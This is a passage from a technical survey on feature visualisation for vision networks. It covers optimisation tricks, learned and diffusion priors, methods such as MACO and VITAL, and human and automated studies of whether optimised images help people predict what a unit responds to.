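An analyst can also change the variables that the ascent adjusts, instead of changing the objective or the image. Suppose x = Mu, where u is the new list of variables and M is an invertible matrix. The gradient with respect to u is Mᵀ∇a, so a step in u changes the image by ηMMᵀ∇a. This technique, called preconditioning, makes the image change faster in some directions and more slowly in others. It does not move the optima, because every image still corresponds to exactly one u and Mᵀ∇a is zero only where ∇a is zero.

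Olah and colleagues use the strengths of the image's waves as the variables. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency, so low frequencies are much stronger than high ones. M therefore multiplies each wave's variable by that wave's typical strength in photographs, then adds up the waves to form the image (the inverse Fourier transform). As a result, equal changes in the variables alter broad shapes much more than fine detail.

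The linear unit with w = (3, −4) and the penalty 2.5|x|² illustrates the effect. A two-pixel image has a low-frequency component, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and a high-frequency component, (x₁ − x₂)/√2. At the optimum, (0.6, −0.8), the two components are −0.14 and 0.99. The table compares ordinary ascent with ascent in which M scales the high-frequency component by ¼. Both runs start from zero with a step size of 0.05.

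| Steps | Low frequency, both methods | High frequency, ordinary ascent | High frequency, rescaled ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.13 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 100 | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 300 | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

After 10 steps, rescaling has the same visible effect as a penalty on high frequencies. After 300 steps the difference has almost gone.

Colour needs similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph's pixels usually rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used a matrix factorisation, the Cholesky decomposition, to find uncorrelated colour variables. If the three colours had equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.9, overall brightness would have 28 times the variance of a pure contrast between colours. In the new variables, a given gradient would then change brightness 28 times as fast as colour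 contrast. This discourages the garish colours that ordinary ascent tends to produce.

It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also regularises it. Olah and colleagues found that the activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so their runs had not converged. This is consistent with preconditioning only speeding up the ascent, in which case the remaining high frequencies would appear in a long enough run. Preconditioning also reduced high-frequency patterns with all other regularisers switched off, but the table shows that an unfinished run can have the same effect, so this does not prove that preconditioning regularises. However, a deep network, unlike the linear example, has many local maxima, and preconditioning may lead the ascent to a different one. It would then affect the final image however long the run continued.

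The scaling matters more than the Fourier transform itself. The transform preserves angles, and lengths up to a constant factor, so ordinary gradient steps on unscaled wave strengths produce the same images as steps on pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi write that a frequency representation inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but their pseudocode includes neither scaling nor an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable. Taken literally, it would rely on its random transformations to reduce noise. With 1,000 steps per image, they obtained recognisable ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples from three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and a vision transformer.

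### The complete recipe from 2017

For most images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimised for 2,560 steps in the Fourier basis with decorrelated colours. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to the size of its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05. Before each step they applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side.
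2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 1, 0.975, 1.025, 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by an angle drawn from −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The recipe uses no total-variation penalty or blurring. It needs 2,560 forward and backward passes per image, or about 13 million to make one image for each of GoogLeNet's 5,000 channels. An implementation has to keep the pixel values within the range of a real image, for instance by passing them through a sigmoid, a smooth function whose output lies between 0 and 1. It then has to normalise them in the same way as the network's training images.

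The original code is Lucid, a library that Google released with notebooks alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018). Lucid depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, which Google replaced long ago, so it is now useful mainly as a reference. PyTorch and its image library torchvision are still maintained in 2026 and provide everything the recipe needs: pretrained networks, automatic gradients, Adam (`torch.optim.Adam`), the inverse Fourier transform (`torch.fft.irfft2`) and the geometric transformations. The optimisation loop takes a few dozen lines of code.

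A first-layer unit is a good test of new code because its best input is known. With the image's L2 norm fixed and all regularisers and transformations switched off, the result should be proportional to the unit's filter. If it isn't, the code has a mistake. Switching the regularisers and transformations back on one at a time then shows how much each distorts the known pattern.

### Diagnosing a poor image

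Plotting the activation at each step helps distinguish problems that look alike. If the image stays grey and the activation stays at exactly zero, the gradient is probably zero. If the activation before ReLU rises slightly and then levels off while the image is still almost grey, the penalty is probably too strong.

Repeated tiles are harder to interpret because they may come from the objective or the network. A channel objective increases with every additional copy of a pattern. A class score often does too, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that pixel-by-pixel changes add local details more easily than they build one coherent object. They leave open whether scattered pieces of bell pepper mean that the network never learned the shape of a whole one. Zhu and Cangelosi interpret the repeated insects in their MobileNet images as a sign that this network relies on local features. Their other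 networks produced fewer repetitions under the same procedure, which gives this interpretation some support, though the tiles alone would not establish it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine noise or a checkerboard | Uneven gradients from strides and pooling | Add jitter and frequency scaling first, then a weak total-variation penalty or occasional blurring |
| Isolated bright spikes | Total variation with β = 1 | Raise β to 1.5 or 2 |
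| Washed-out edges | Too much blurring, or a strong total-variation penalty with β = 2 | Weaken the penalty or blur less often |
| Repeated tiles | An objective that rewards every copy of the pattern | Target one unit, concentrate changes near the centre, or start from an average of real images |
| Grey image | Zero gradient after ReLU, a penalty that outweighs the activation, or steps that are too small | Maximise the value before ReLU, try another start, weaken the penalty or increase the step size |
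| Artefacts along the edges | The border between the image and the zeros that the network adds around it, or gaps left by shifting | Pad before transforming and crop afterwards, and choose a unit away from the border |
| Extreme colours | No limit on pixel values, or correlated colour variables | Use a sigmoid or a range penalty, and decorrelate the colours |

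## Making optimised images natural and varied

Jitter, blurring and frequency scaling remove most of the noise from an optimised image, but the result rarely looks like a photograph, and for recent deep networks it is often unreadable. A stronger image prior makes it look more natural, but an analyst can then no longer be sure whether something in the image comes from the network under study or from the prior.

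In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write most methods as special cases of one update:

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(y|x) + ε₂∇log p(x) + noise

Here p(y|x) is the softmax probability of the target y given the image x, p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the weight of each term. Plain gradient ascent leaves out the prior p(x) and the noise, so it treats all images as equally likely. An L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian p(x) centred on the average image. Stronger priors describe natural images in much more detail.

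Suppose a search for the class "lawn mower" maximises the activation plus log p(x), and has only three images to choose from:

| Image | Activation | log p(x) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30 | −60 | −30 |
| Lawn mower on a bare floor | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Lawn mower on grass | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The learned prior keeps the search from ending in noise, but it also puts the lawn mower on grass. The grass has no effect on the activation and appears only because photographs of lawn mowers usually include it. Dataset examples have the same weakness, and *Feature Visualization* describes optimisation with a strong learned prior as similar to searching a dataset.

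### Optimising the code of an image generator

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, optimise the code y instead of the pixels. If G is the generator, they maximise

a(G(y)) − λ|y|

with λ = 0.005. The backward pass runs from the target to the pixels, as before, and then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. After each step, the procedure also clips every number in the code to a range typical of real images.

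The generator had learned to rebuild photographs from codes of 4,096 numbers, which are the activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. It was trained to match the original pixels, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and fool another network trained to tell generated images from real ones. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, but a small change in the code can move it in at most 4,096 independent directions. Each direction changes many pixels together, so isolated noise is hard to produce. Codes from convolutional layers worked less well and gave repeated fragments, possibly because each number in them controls only a small part of the image.

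Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with those of earlier methods by eye and chose the settings that gave the best-looking results. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target and how recognisable it was, so a recognisable image is not evidence of a strong response.

They also argue that if an image optimised for "lawn mower" contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. This inference is reasonable with a weak prior, but a generator trained on photographs could add the grass itself.

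Some of their results indicate how much the generator contributes to the images. When they trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, the generated images had swapped colours too. The generator can therefore produce at least some unnatural images when these activate the target network's units. But it drew the faces of people and animals badly, even for units that seemed to detect them. The images were also worse for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for ResNet-50, perhaps because the generator suits networks similar to CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less easily through deeper networks. In either case, an analyst who compares networks this way could mistake a limitation of the method for a difference in what the networks learned.

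Optimising images through a generator can still reveal unexpected behaviour in a network. The 2019 survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no bird. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network still mentioned one. The edited photograph is stronger evidence because it did not come from a generator.

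### Fixing the magnitudes and optimising the phase

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, use a prior that needs no second network. They first examined why the 2017 Fourier recipe fails on newer networks. Images optimised with it for the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Older networks such as VGG did not have this problem.

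Their method, MACO, rules out the excess by construction. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, r holds the average magnitudes of natural images and φ holds the phases. It maximises the average activation over random transformations by changing φ alone. This halves the number of variables and removes the need to choose a penalty weight. The transformations are random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average, and added noise.

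Phase alone can change a picture considerably. For example, the sum of the waves sin t and ⅓ sin 3t rises steeply at t = 0 and then forms a plateau, like a bright area with a sharp edge. Shifting the second wave by half its cycle keeps both magnitudes the same but turns the sum into a difference, which is flat at t = 0 and has a single narrow peak of 1.33, like a bright line.

The constraint also excludes some images that a unit might respond to. For example, MACO cannot produce a picture filled with uniform narrow stripes, because such a picture has nearly all its strength at a few frequencies. It can still produce stripes in part of a picture.

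Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier recipe and with optimisation in pixel space, using images for 500 classes from each of three networks. They used three measures:

- The plausibility score is the distance between an optimised image and real images of the class, measured in the network's own intermediate activations. For ResNetV2, a revised version of ResNet, it was 1,248 with MACO, 1,837 with the Fourier recipe and 1,933 in pixel space, where lower is better.
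- FID compares the features that a separate network computes for a set of generated images and a set of real ones. The scores were 313, 318 and 346, again with lower being better, so MACO's advantage over the Fourier recipe was small.
- Transferability is the accuracy with which other networks classify the images. Six networks classified 82 to 97% of MACO's images for ResNetV2 correctly, against 20 to 64% for the Fourier recipe.

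Plausibility and FID measure how closely the images resemble real ones. Transferability is higher when many networks associate the patterns in an image with the class, so an image that faithfully shows something only one network relies on would score badly.

A further test on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, showed the trade-off between natural-looking images and strong activation. The complete method reached an average class score of 5.1. Removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the score to 11.7, but increased the distance from real images from 572 to 707. Fel and colleagues warn that realism is not the same as explanation, and that an image may have to depart from natural magnitudes to show a misleading cue the network relies on.

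The mask requires almost no extra computation. MACO averages the gradient at each pixel over the whole run and makes pixels with small gradients transparent. This hides background that the optimisation hardly used, without changing the image underneath.

### Matching the activations of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match a new image to reference images that activate the target, instead of maximising the target's activation. They adjust the new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a channel inside the network, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

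For each channel in those layers, VITAL sorts the activations of every reference image and averages the sorted lists. Suppose the average for four positions is 0, 0, 2, 6, and the new image's activations are 3, 0, 9, 1. VITAL pairs the values by rank, which gives the targets 2, 0, 6, 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, (1 + 0 + 9 + 1)/4 = 2.75. Minimising it pulls the excessive 9 down towards 6, and in the same way discourages dozens of copies of an eye when the reference images contain only one or two. But sorting discards position, so the loss does not control where high values occur in the picture. This may explain why VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

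Matching alone would also copy things that often appear alongside the pattern. If the target detects only beaks, for example, matching could still add grass to the image, because channels that detect grass are active in many photographs of birds. When the target is a channel inside the network, VITAL reduces this problem by multiplying each activation by its relevance to the target before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the target's activation back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it.

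Relevance weighting is optional for whole classes. For the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image shows a mushroom with its stem if weighting is not used, but mainly the cap and the colour of the spore print if it is. People recognise the complete mushroom more easily, but the version without a stem is probably closer to what the network uses.

The table gives results for class images from ResNet50. DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses activation statistics but cannot visualise channels inside a network. CLIP is a separate network trained to match images with text.

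| Method | Correctly classified by ResNet50 | Correctly classified by CLIP | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

Images that resemble photographs score better on both FID and CLIP's accuracy, and VITAL uses photographs as its references. ResNet50's own accuracy is closer to a test of faithfulness, but an ordinary photograph of the class can also pass it, regardless of what else is in the photograph.

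The low figure for MACO is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results, in which other networks recognised most of its images. The two studies used different ResNet versions, image sizes and optimisers, so MACO's performance may depend heavily on the implementation.

Görgün and colleagues also tested how much the references matter by adding images from other classes to them. With 20 such images, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50's stayed at 99.9%. The network's own classification therefore did not show that the references had changed the picture.

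AUC gives the probability that a generated image activates a channel more strongly than one of the 50 real images that activate it most. Across 90 channels inside ResNet50, it was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier recipe and 0.26 for MACO. These scores confirm that VITAL's images activate their target channels, but AUC doesn't measure how natural the images look or identify which part of an image causes the activation.

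### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such a model as the prior. They aim for a whole distribution of images, q, that reaches a chosen average activation while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

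q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where s(x) is the target's activation and β increases with the required average. If only three images existed, β would change their probabilities as follows:

| Image | Activation s | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90.0% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| B | 2 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| C | 4 | 1.0% | 25.9% | 83.7% |

Plain activation maximisation would always return C. Sampling from q also returns B, in proportion to how natural it is and how strongly it activates the target.

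Their procedure, EnergyDPS, draws such samples approximately:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Estimate the finished image from the current noisy one.
3. Remove some of the noise in the usual way.
4. Compute the target's activation on the estimated image, and move the noisy image along the gradient of that activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

Exact sampling would require a correction at each noise level that is generally impossible to compute, and step 4 substitutes a simpler one.

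Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features that a sparse autoencoder variant had found in a DINOv3 convolutional network, which learns without labels. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of a diffusion model. A prompt limits the search to images that it can describe, and many features have no obvious description. DEXTER, a related method that searches for actual words, reached an activation of only 1.4 on one feature, while the other methods reached about 15.

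| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 96 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM measure the visual quality of a single image. Human raters also found the concepts in EnergyDPS images clearer. Zhou and colleagues had tuned all three visualisation methods to produce similar activations, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show whether the visible content is what activates the feature.

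Matching activations cannot settle this, as one of their own experiments shows. They added a second objective to EnergyDPS, which was to match a text prompt describing a great white shark. As the match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41, the images changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally, and a prior can influence which of them the analyst gets.

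The choice of diffusion model matters for the same reason. With a model trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the NRQM score hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only relative to the chosen prior, and that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns that the network uses. An analyst can repeat a visualisation with a different prior. A pattern that appears with both is less likely to come from either one, unless the priors share a bias.

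### Why one optimum can hide other patterns

Even with a perfect prior, a single best image may not show everything a channel responds to. If a channel has an activation of 10 for golf balls, 9.8 for tennis balls and 9.5 for footballs, the best image shows a golf ball, although the channel hardly distinguishes between the three. Starting the optimisation from different random noise doesn't reliably help, because many runs end in similar images.

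An image optimised for maximum activation can also omit whatever causes moderate activations. Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing activations for one DINOv3 feature. Images at low activations showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, while those at high activations consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings.

Another reason is statistical. The most probable image in a distribution can be unlike practically every image drawn from it. For example, if images have 1,000 pixels whose values are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is zero everywhere. But the length of a random image, the square root of its summed squared values, is typically about 32, and the probability that it is less than half of that is below e⁻¹⁴⁰.

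### Starting from clusters of real images

One remedy is to make a separate image for each type of input. Nguyen (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, calls these types facets. The procedure groups similar training images, averages the images in each group and starts one optimisation from each average. For the class "grocery store", this gave eight facets, including storefronts and rows of produce. The separate images also had more suitable colours and a more coherent layout than a single image combining the facets.

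The groups, like a ranking of dataset examples, can only include images from the dataset. If the analyst asks for too few groups, one average may mix several types of image. Olah and colleagues judged that starting optimisation from varied real images had limited success.

VITAL allows a similar approach with more influence over the result, because the references affect every step, not just the start. Görgün and colleagues divided the patches that activate a ResNet50 channel into clusters and matched each cluster separately. Channel 485 responded to burritos and dogs' bodies, and channel 909 to mattresses and racing cars. Channel 1,524 had separate clusters for submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a family of songbirds). MACO's single image for each of these channels mixed the unrelated patterns.

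### Adding a diversity term

Another remedy is to optimise several images at once and penalise similarity between them. *Feature Visualization* measures similarity with a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

G(i, j) = Σ h(n, x, y, i) h(n, x, y, j), summed over all positions x, y

For the images a and b, let G_a and G_b be these matrices, each written out as one long list of numbers. The diversity term is

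C = −Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) (G_a · G_b) / (|G_a| |G_b|)

The optimisation maximises the target's activation on all the images plus C times a chosen weight. Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which lies between 0 and 1 for activations after ReLU.

A simple example is a layer with one channel for stripes, one for dots, and only two positions. Image a has a stripe activation of 2 at the left position and zeros elsewhere, so its matrix has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). Moving the stripes to the right position gives the same matrix and a similarity of 1, so the term doesn't reward merely moving a pattern. Replacing the stripes with dots gives the rows (0, 0) and (0, 4) and a similarity of 0. If stripes and dots both have an activation of 2 at the left position, all four entries are 4, and the similarity to image a is 16/(4 × 8) = 0.5.

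The diversity term's weight has to be large enough to separate the images but small enough to keep their activations high. Olah and colleagues note that the term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. The target's activation on each image is therefore worth recording, because a much lower activation on one image may mean that the diversity term shaped it in ways that reduced the activation.

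The 2019 survey lists other ways to increase variety. Adding noise at every optimisation step can move the search to a different pattern, and in a generator with a learned prior over its codes, this gave more varied images than the 2016 method. Activating two units together also increases variety. For example, activating "candle" with "castle" gave a different picture of candles from activating it with "piano".

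### Three channels in GoogLeNet

*Feature Visualization* applies the diversity term to several channels of GoogLeNet, and three of them need different interpretations.

The plain optimised image for channel 143 of layer mixed4a resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes and only downward-curving edges. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. This suggests that the channel responds mainly to fur texture and does not depend on eyes or the outline of a head, and the real images support this reading. Images without eyes are more informative here than images with them, because the diversity term can introduce eyes as an artefact. If the activation stays high without eyes, the channel does not require them.

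For channel 9 of mixed5a, a later layer, the diverse images show several kinds of ball that differ considerably in appearance. The images do not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Clusters of real images might separate them better, but they reveal less about how the channel responds to images unlike those in the dataset.

No single description covers the cats, foxes and cars that activate channel 55 of mixed4e. An analyst who saw only the animal faces among its diverse optimised images would wrongly predict its response to a car. More images would show the mixture but not explain it, so it may be better to visualise a learned direction or an autoencoder feature next.

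Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on the DINOv3 network to test whether autoencoder features give clearer images than single neurons. For 100 neurons and 100 features, the language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly sets of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90, and 28% of neurons and 74% of features scored above 2.5. This was a small pilot with one automated rater, and it measured only how clear the images were. A feature with a clear set could still respond to other things that the four images do not show.

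## Checking whether a visualisation describes the unit

An image can look clear and activate a channel strongly, and still give people the wrong idea of what the channel does. A stricter test is whether someone who has seen the image can predict the channel's activation on new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls the benefit "explanation utility" and defines it as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

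on examples that played no part in producing the explanation. The subtraction matters because people can often guess well without any explanation.

### Choosing the photograph that activates a channel more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on channels inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activate it very weakly. These reference images were either optimised with the 2017 recipe or real ImageNet photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

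In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images, 92% with real ones, and close to 50% with no reference images. With real images they were also more confident, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. Optimised images therefore carry a good deal of information about a channel, but real photographs carry more and are far easier to obtain.

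A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images and whether participants also saw weakly activating ones. Real images did better in all four arrangements, including these two:

| Reference images | Optimised | Real |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The experiment in the lower row used the same setup as the first. Accuracy for real images hardly changed, but accuracy for optimised images fell from 82% to 72%, so neither figure should count as a precise estimate.

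Participants' experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the channels were chosen at random or hand-picked for their interpretable visualisations, which partly answers the worry that publications show only unusually informative examples. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimised images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret.

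### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The supposed advantage of optimisation over real images is that it leaves out things that merely accompany the cause of an activation. Asking participants to choose between two unrelated photographs hardly tests this. If a channel responds to hummingbirds, a participant who thinks it detects the feeders beside them will still usually pick the right photograph.

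In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square, placed to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought had the higher activation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, and each crowd worker saw only one type of reference image.

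Without reference images, crowd workers were right in 60% of trials. Optimised images raised this to 67%, an explanation utility of 7 percentage points. Real photographs, a mixture of real and optimised images, and photographs blurred except for the most important patch all gave 66 to 67%. The four types did not differ significantly.

Simple strategies that need no reference images did almost as well. Choosing the copy whose main object is less covered gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied area. The two researchers, who knew the task and were motivated to do well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness among the workers is unlikely to explain the low accuracies.

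One limit of the task is that the square covers about 16% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so it can easily hide both the bird and the feeder. The difference in activation between the two copies also varied widely, and accuracy tended to rise with it. The blurred photographs directed attention to the patch that mattered but helped no more than the other reference images, so something besides the reference images may have lowered the scores. The experiment gives no evidence that optimised images are better than photographs at distinguishing what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, but a more precise intervention might.

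*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the same task to compare MACO, with and without its transparency mask, against the 2017 recipe and a condition without visualisations. The networks are VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and all the units come from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class. A participant who recognises the class in a visualisation can use general knowledge to decide which part of the photograph matters. Success on this version of the task would therefore be weak evidence that the visualisations describe channels inside a network, which have no names.

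### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network on which researchers had refined the 2017 recipe. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them answered for each of the 767 units.

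With real reference images, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million brought no improvement. To compare networks fairly, the researchers had to replace hand-tuned settings with an automatic procedure. It chose the number of optimisation steps and the weight of the diversity term so that the visualisations activated their units to a comparable degree.

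Real images were more helpful than optimised ones for every network. The gap was smaller for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because its optimised images were substantially more informative than those of the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the idea that the noise in optimised images is related to adversarial patterns.

Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made the task slightly harder. For two versions of ResNet-50, they replaced the most strongly activating test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations, and made the weakly activating ones less extreme to match. The new strongly activating photographs still activated the unit more than 99% of the dataset did, but participants shown optimised reference images did little better than chance, and those shown real images also did much worse than before. Units that people understood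 well in the easier version were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder one.

Moderate activations could have different causes from the extreme ones that the reference images show. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) argue against this because the activations have a single-peaked distribution that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme responses. This argument isn't conclusive, since a channel that responds to both cats and cars could also have a single-peaked distribution if both produce a similar range of activations. Either way, an analyst can learn little about the rest of the range from reference images taken from the very top.

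### Correcting for correct guesses

Colin and colleagues (2026) showed that ruling out the wrong answer inflates accuracy in the two-photograph task. The size of this effect varies between networks. With uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones, baseline accuracy was 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, and 60.0% for ResNet-50.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting their baselines reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. Small differences in the 2023 ranking are therefore unreliable. The same flaw cannot explain the whole advantage of real images over optimised ones, because Borowski and colleagues also found that advantage when participants saw no weakly activating images.

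Colin and colleagues (2026) instead used location and description tasks, which don't offer participants a wrong answer to rule out. They compared each click on a new image with a heatmap of the feature's activity, and set the score so that clicking on a place with average activity gives 0.5. For example, if the average activity in an image is higher than the activity at 70% of its pixels, a click on a pixel that exceeds 91% of them scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.85. For the written descriptions, they used CLIP to measure how well each one fits the image areas that activate the feature most, and also measured how closely different people's descriptions agree.

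Across six vision transformers, neither score correlated significantly with accuracy on ImageNet. Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result agrees with the 2023 finding that better networks are not automatically easier to interpret. In networks where feature activity was concentrated in smaller areas, features were easier to locate (a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six networks) and easier to describe. The 2023 study found no reliable relationship of this kind when comparing individual units. Both results can be true, since one compares networks and the other compares units, but they make concentrated activity a poor reason to trust the visualisation of a particular channel.

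Participants in the 2026 study saw one optimised image (made with MACO), nine real images and nine heatmaps for each feature. The results therefore reflect all of these together and can't show how much the optimised image contributed.

### Replacing the participants with a score

Testing every channel of GoogLeNet with human participants in this way would cost about $25,000, according to the 2023 study. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed computing an index of interpretability, checking it against human judgements, and then replacing the human participants with simulated ones. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the two-photograph task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

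Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers adjusted to match human judgements. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity of a test photograph q to a set E. For the strongly activating test photograph q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻, the procedure computes

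Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets how quickly the probability rises. The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ₊ is 0.20, Δ₋ is −0.05, and their difference is 0.25. The paper gives α as 0.16. Multiplying the difference by α gives p = 0.51, and p could never exceed 0.66 if similarities lie between −1 and 1. But the paper reports scores of up to 0.99, so an implementation should probably divide by α instead, which gives p = 0.83 in this example.

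Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) fitted α, the only parameter that needed fitting, on 5% of the units from the 2023 study. Across that study's units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Each unit's human accuracy comes from about 30 answers, so even a perfect score would have a correlation of only about 0.82.

They also tested predictions made in advance. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 from those not yet tested with people, then recruited 236 participants. Human accuracy was highest for the high-scoring units, lowest for the low-scoring units, and in between for random units. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, because the predictions could have turned out wrong.

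Automation made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have lower interpretability scores. This trend was clearer than the one found with real images in the nine networks studied in 2023.

The score shares the weaknesses of the task it replaces. It will be high whenever a channel's top photographs resemble one another and differ from the weakest ones, even if the resemblance comes from the feeder and the channel responds to the bird. It may also be higher when wrong answers can be ruled out, because Zimmermann and colleagues calibrated it on human accuracies that include this effect. The main results use real photographs as references, so they measure how well dataset examples explain a unit. Assessing optimised images requires computing the score with those images as references.

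Other automatic measures describe the examples without simulating a prediction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a channel's examples into representations of their meaning. Its measures include how clear the examples' common theme is and whether they contain several distinct themes. User studies compare such measures with human perception. These measures can help an analyst decide which channels to examine first, but a clear theme among the examples may not be what causes the activation.

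### Whether the experiments test the right use

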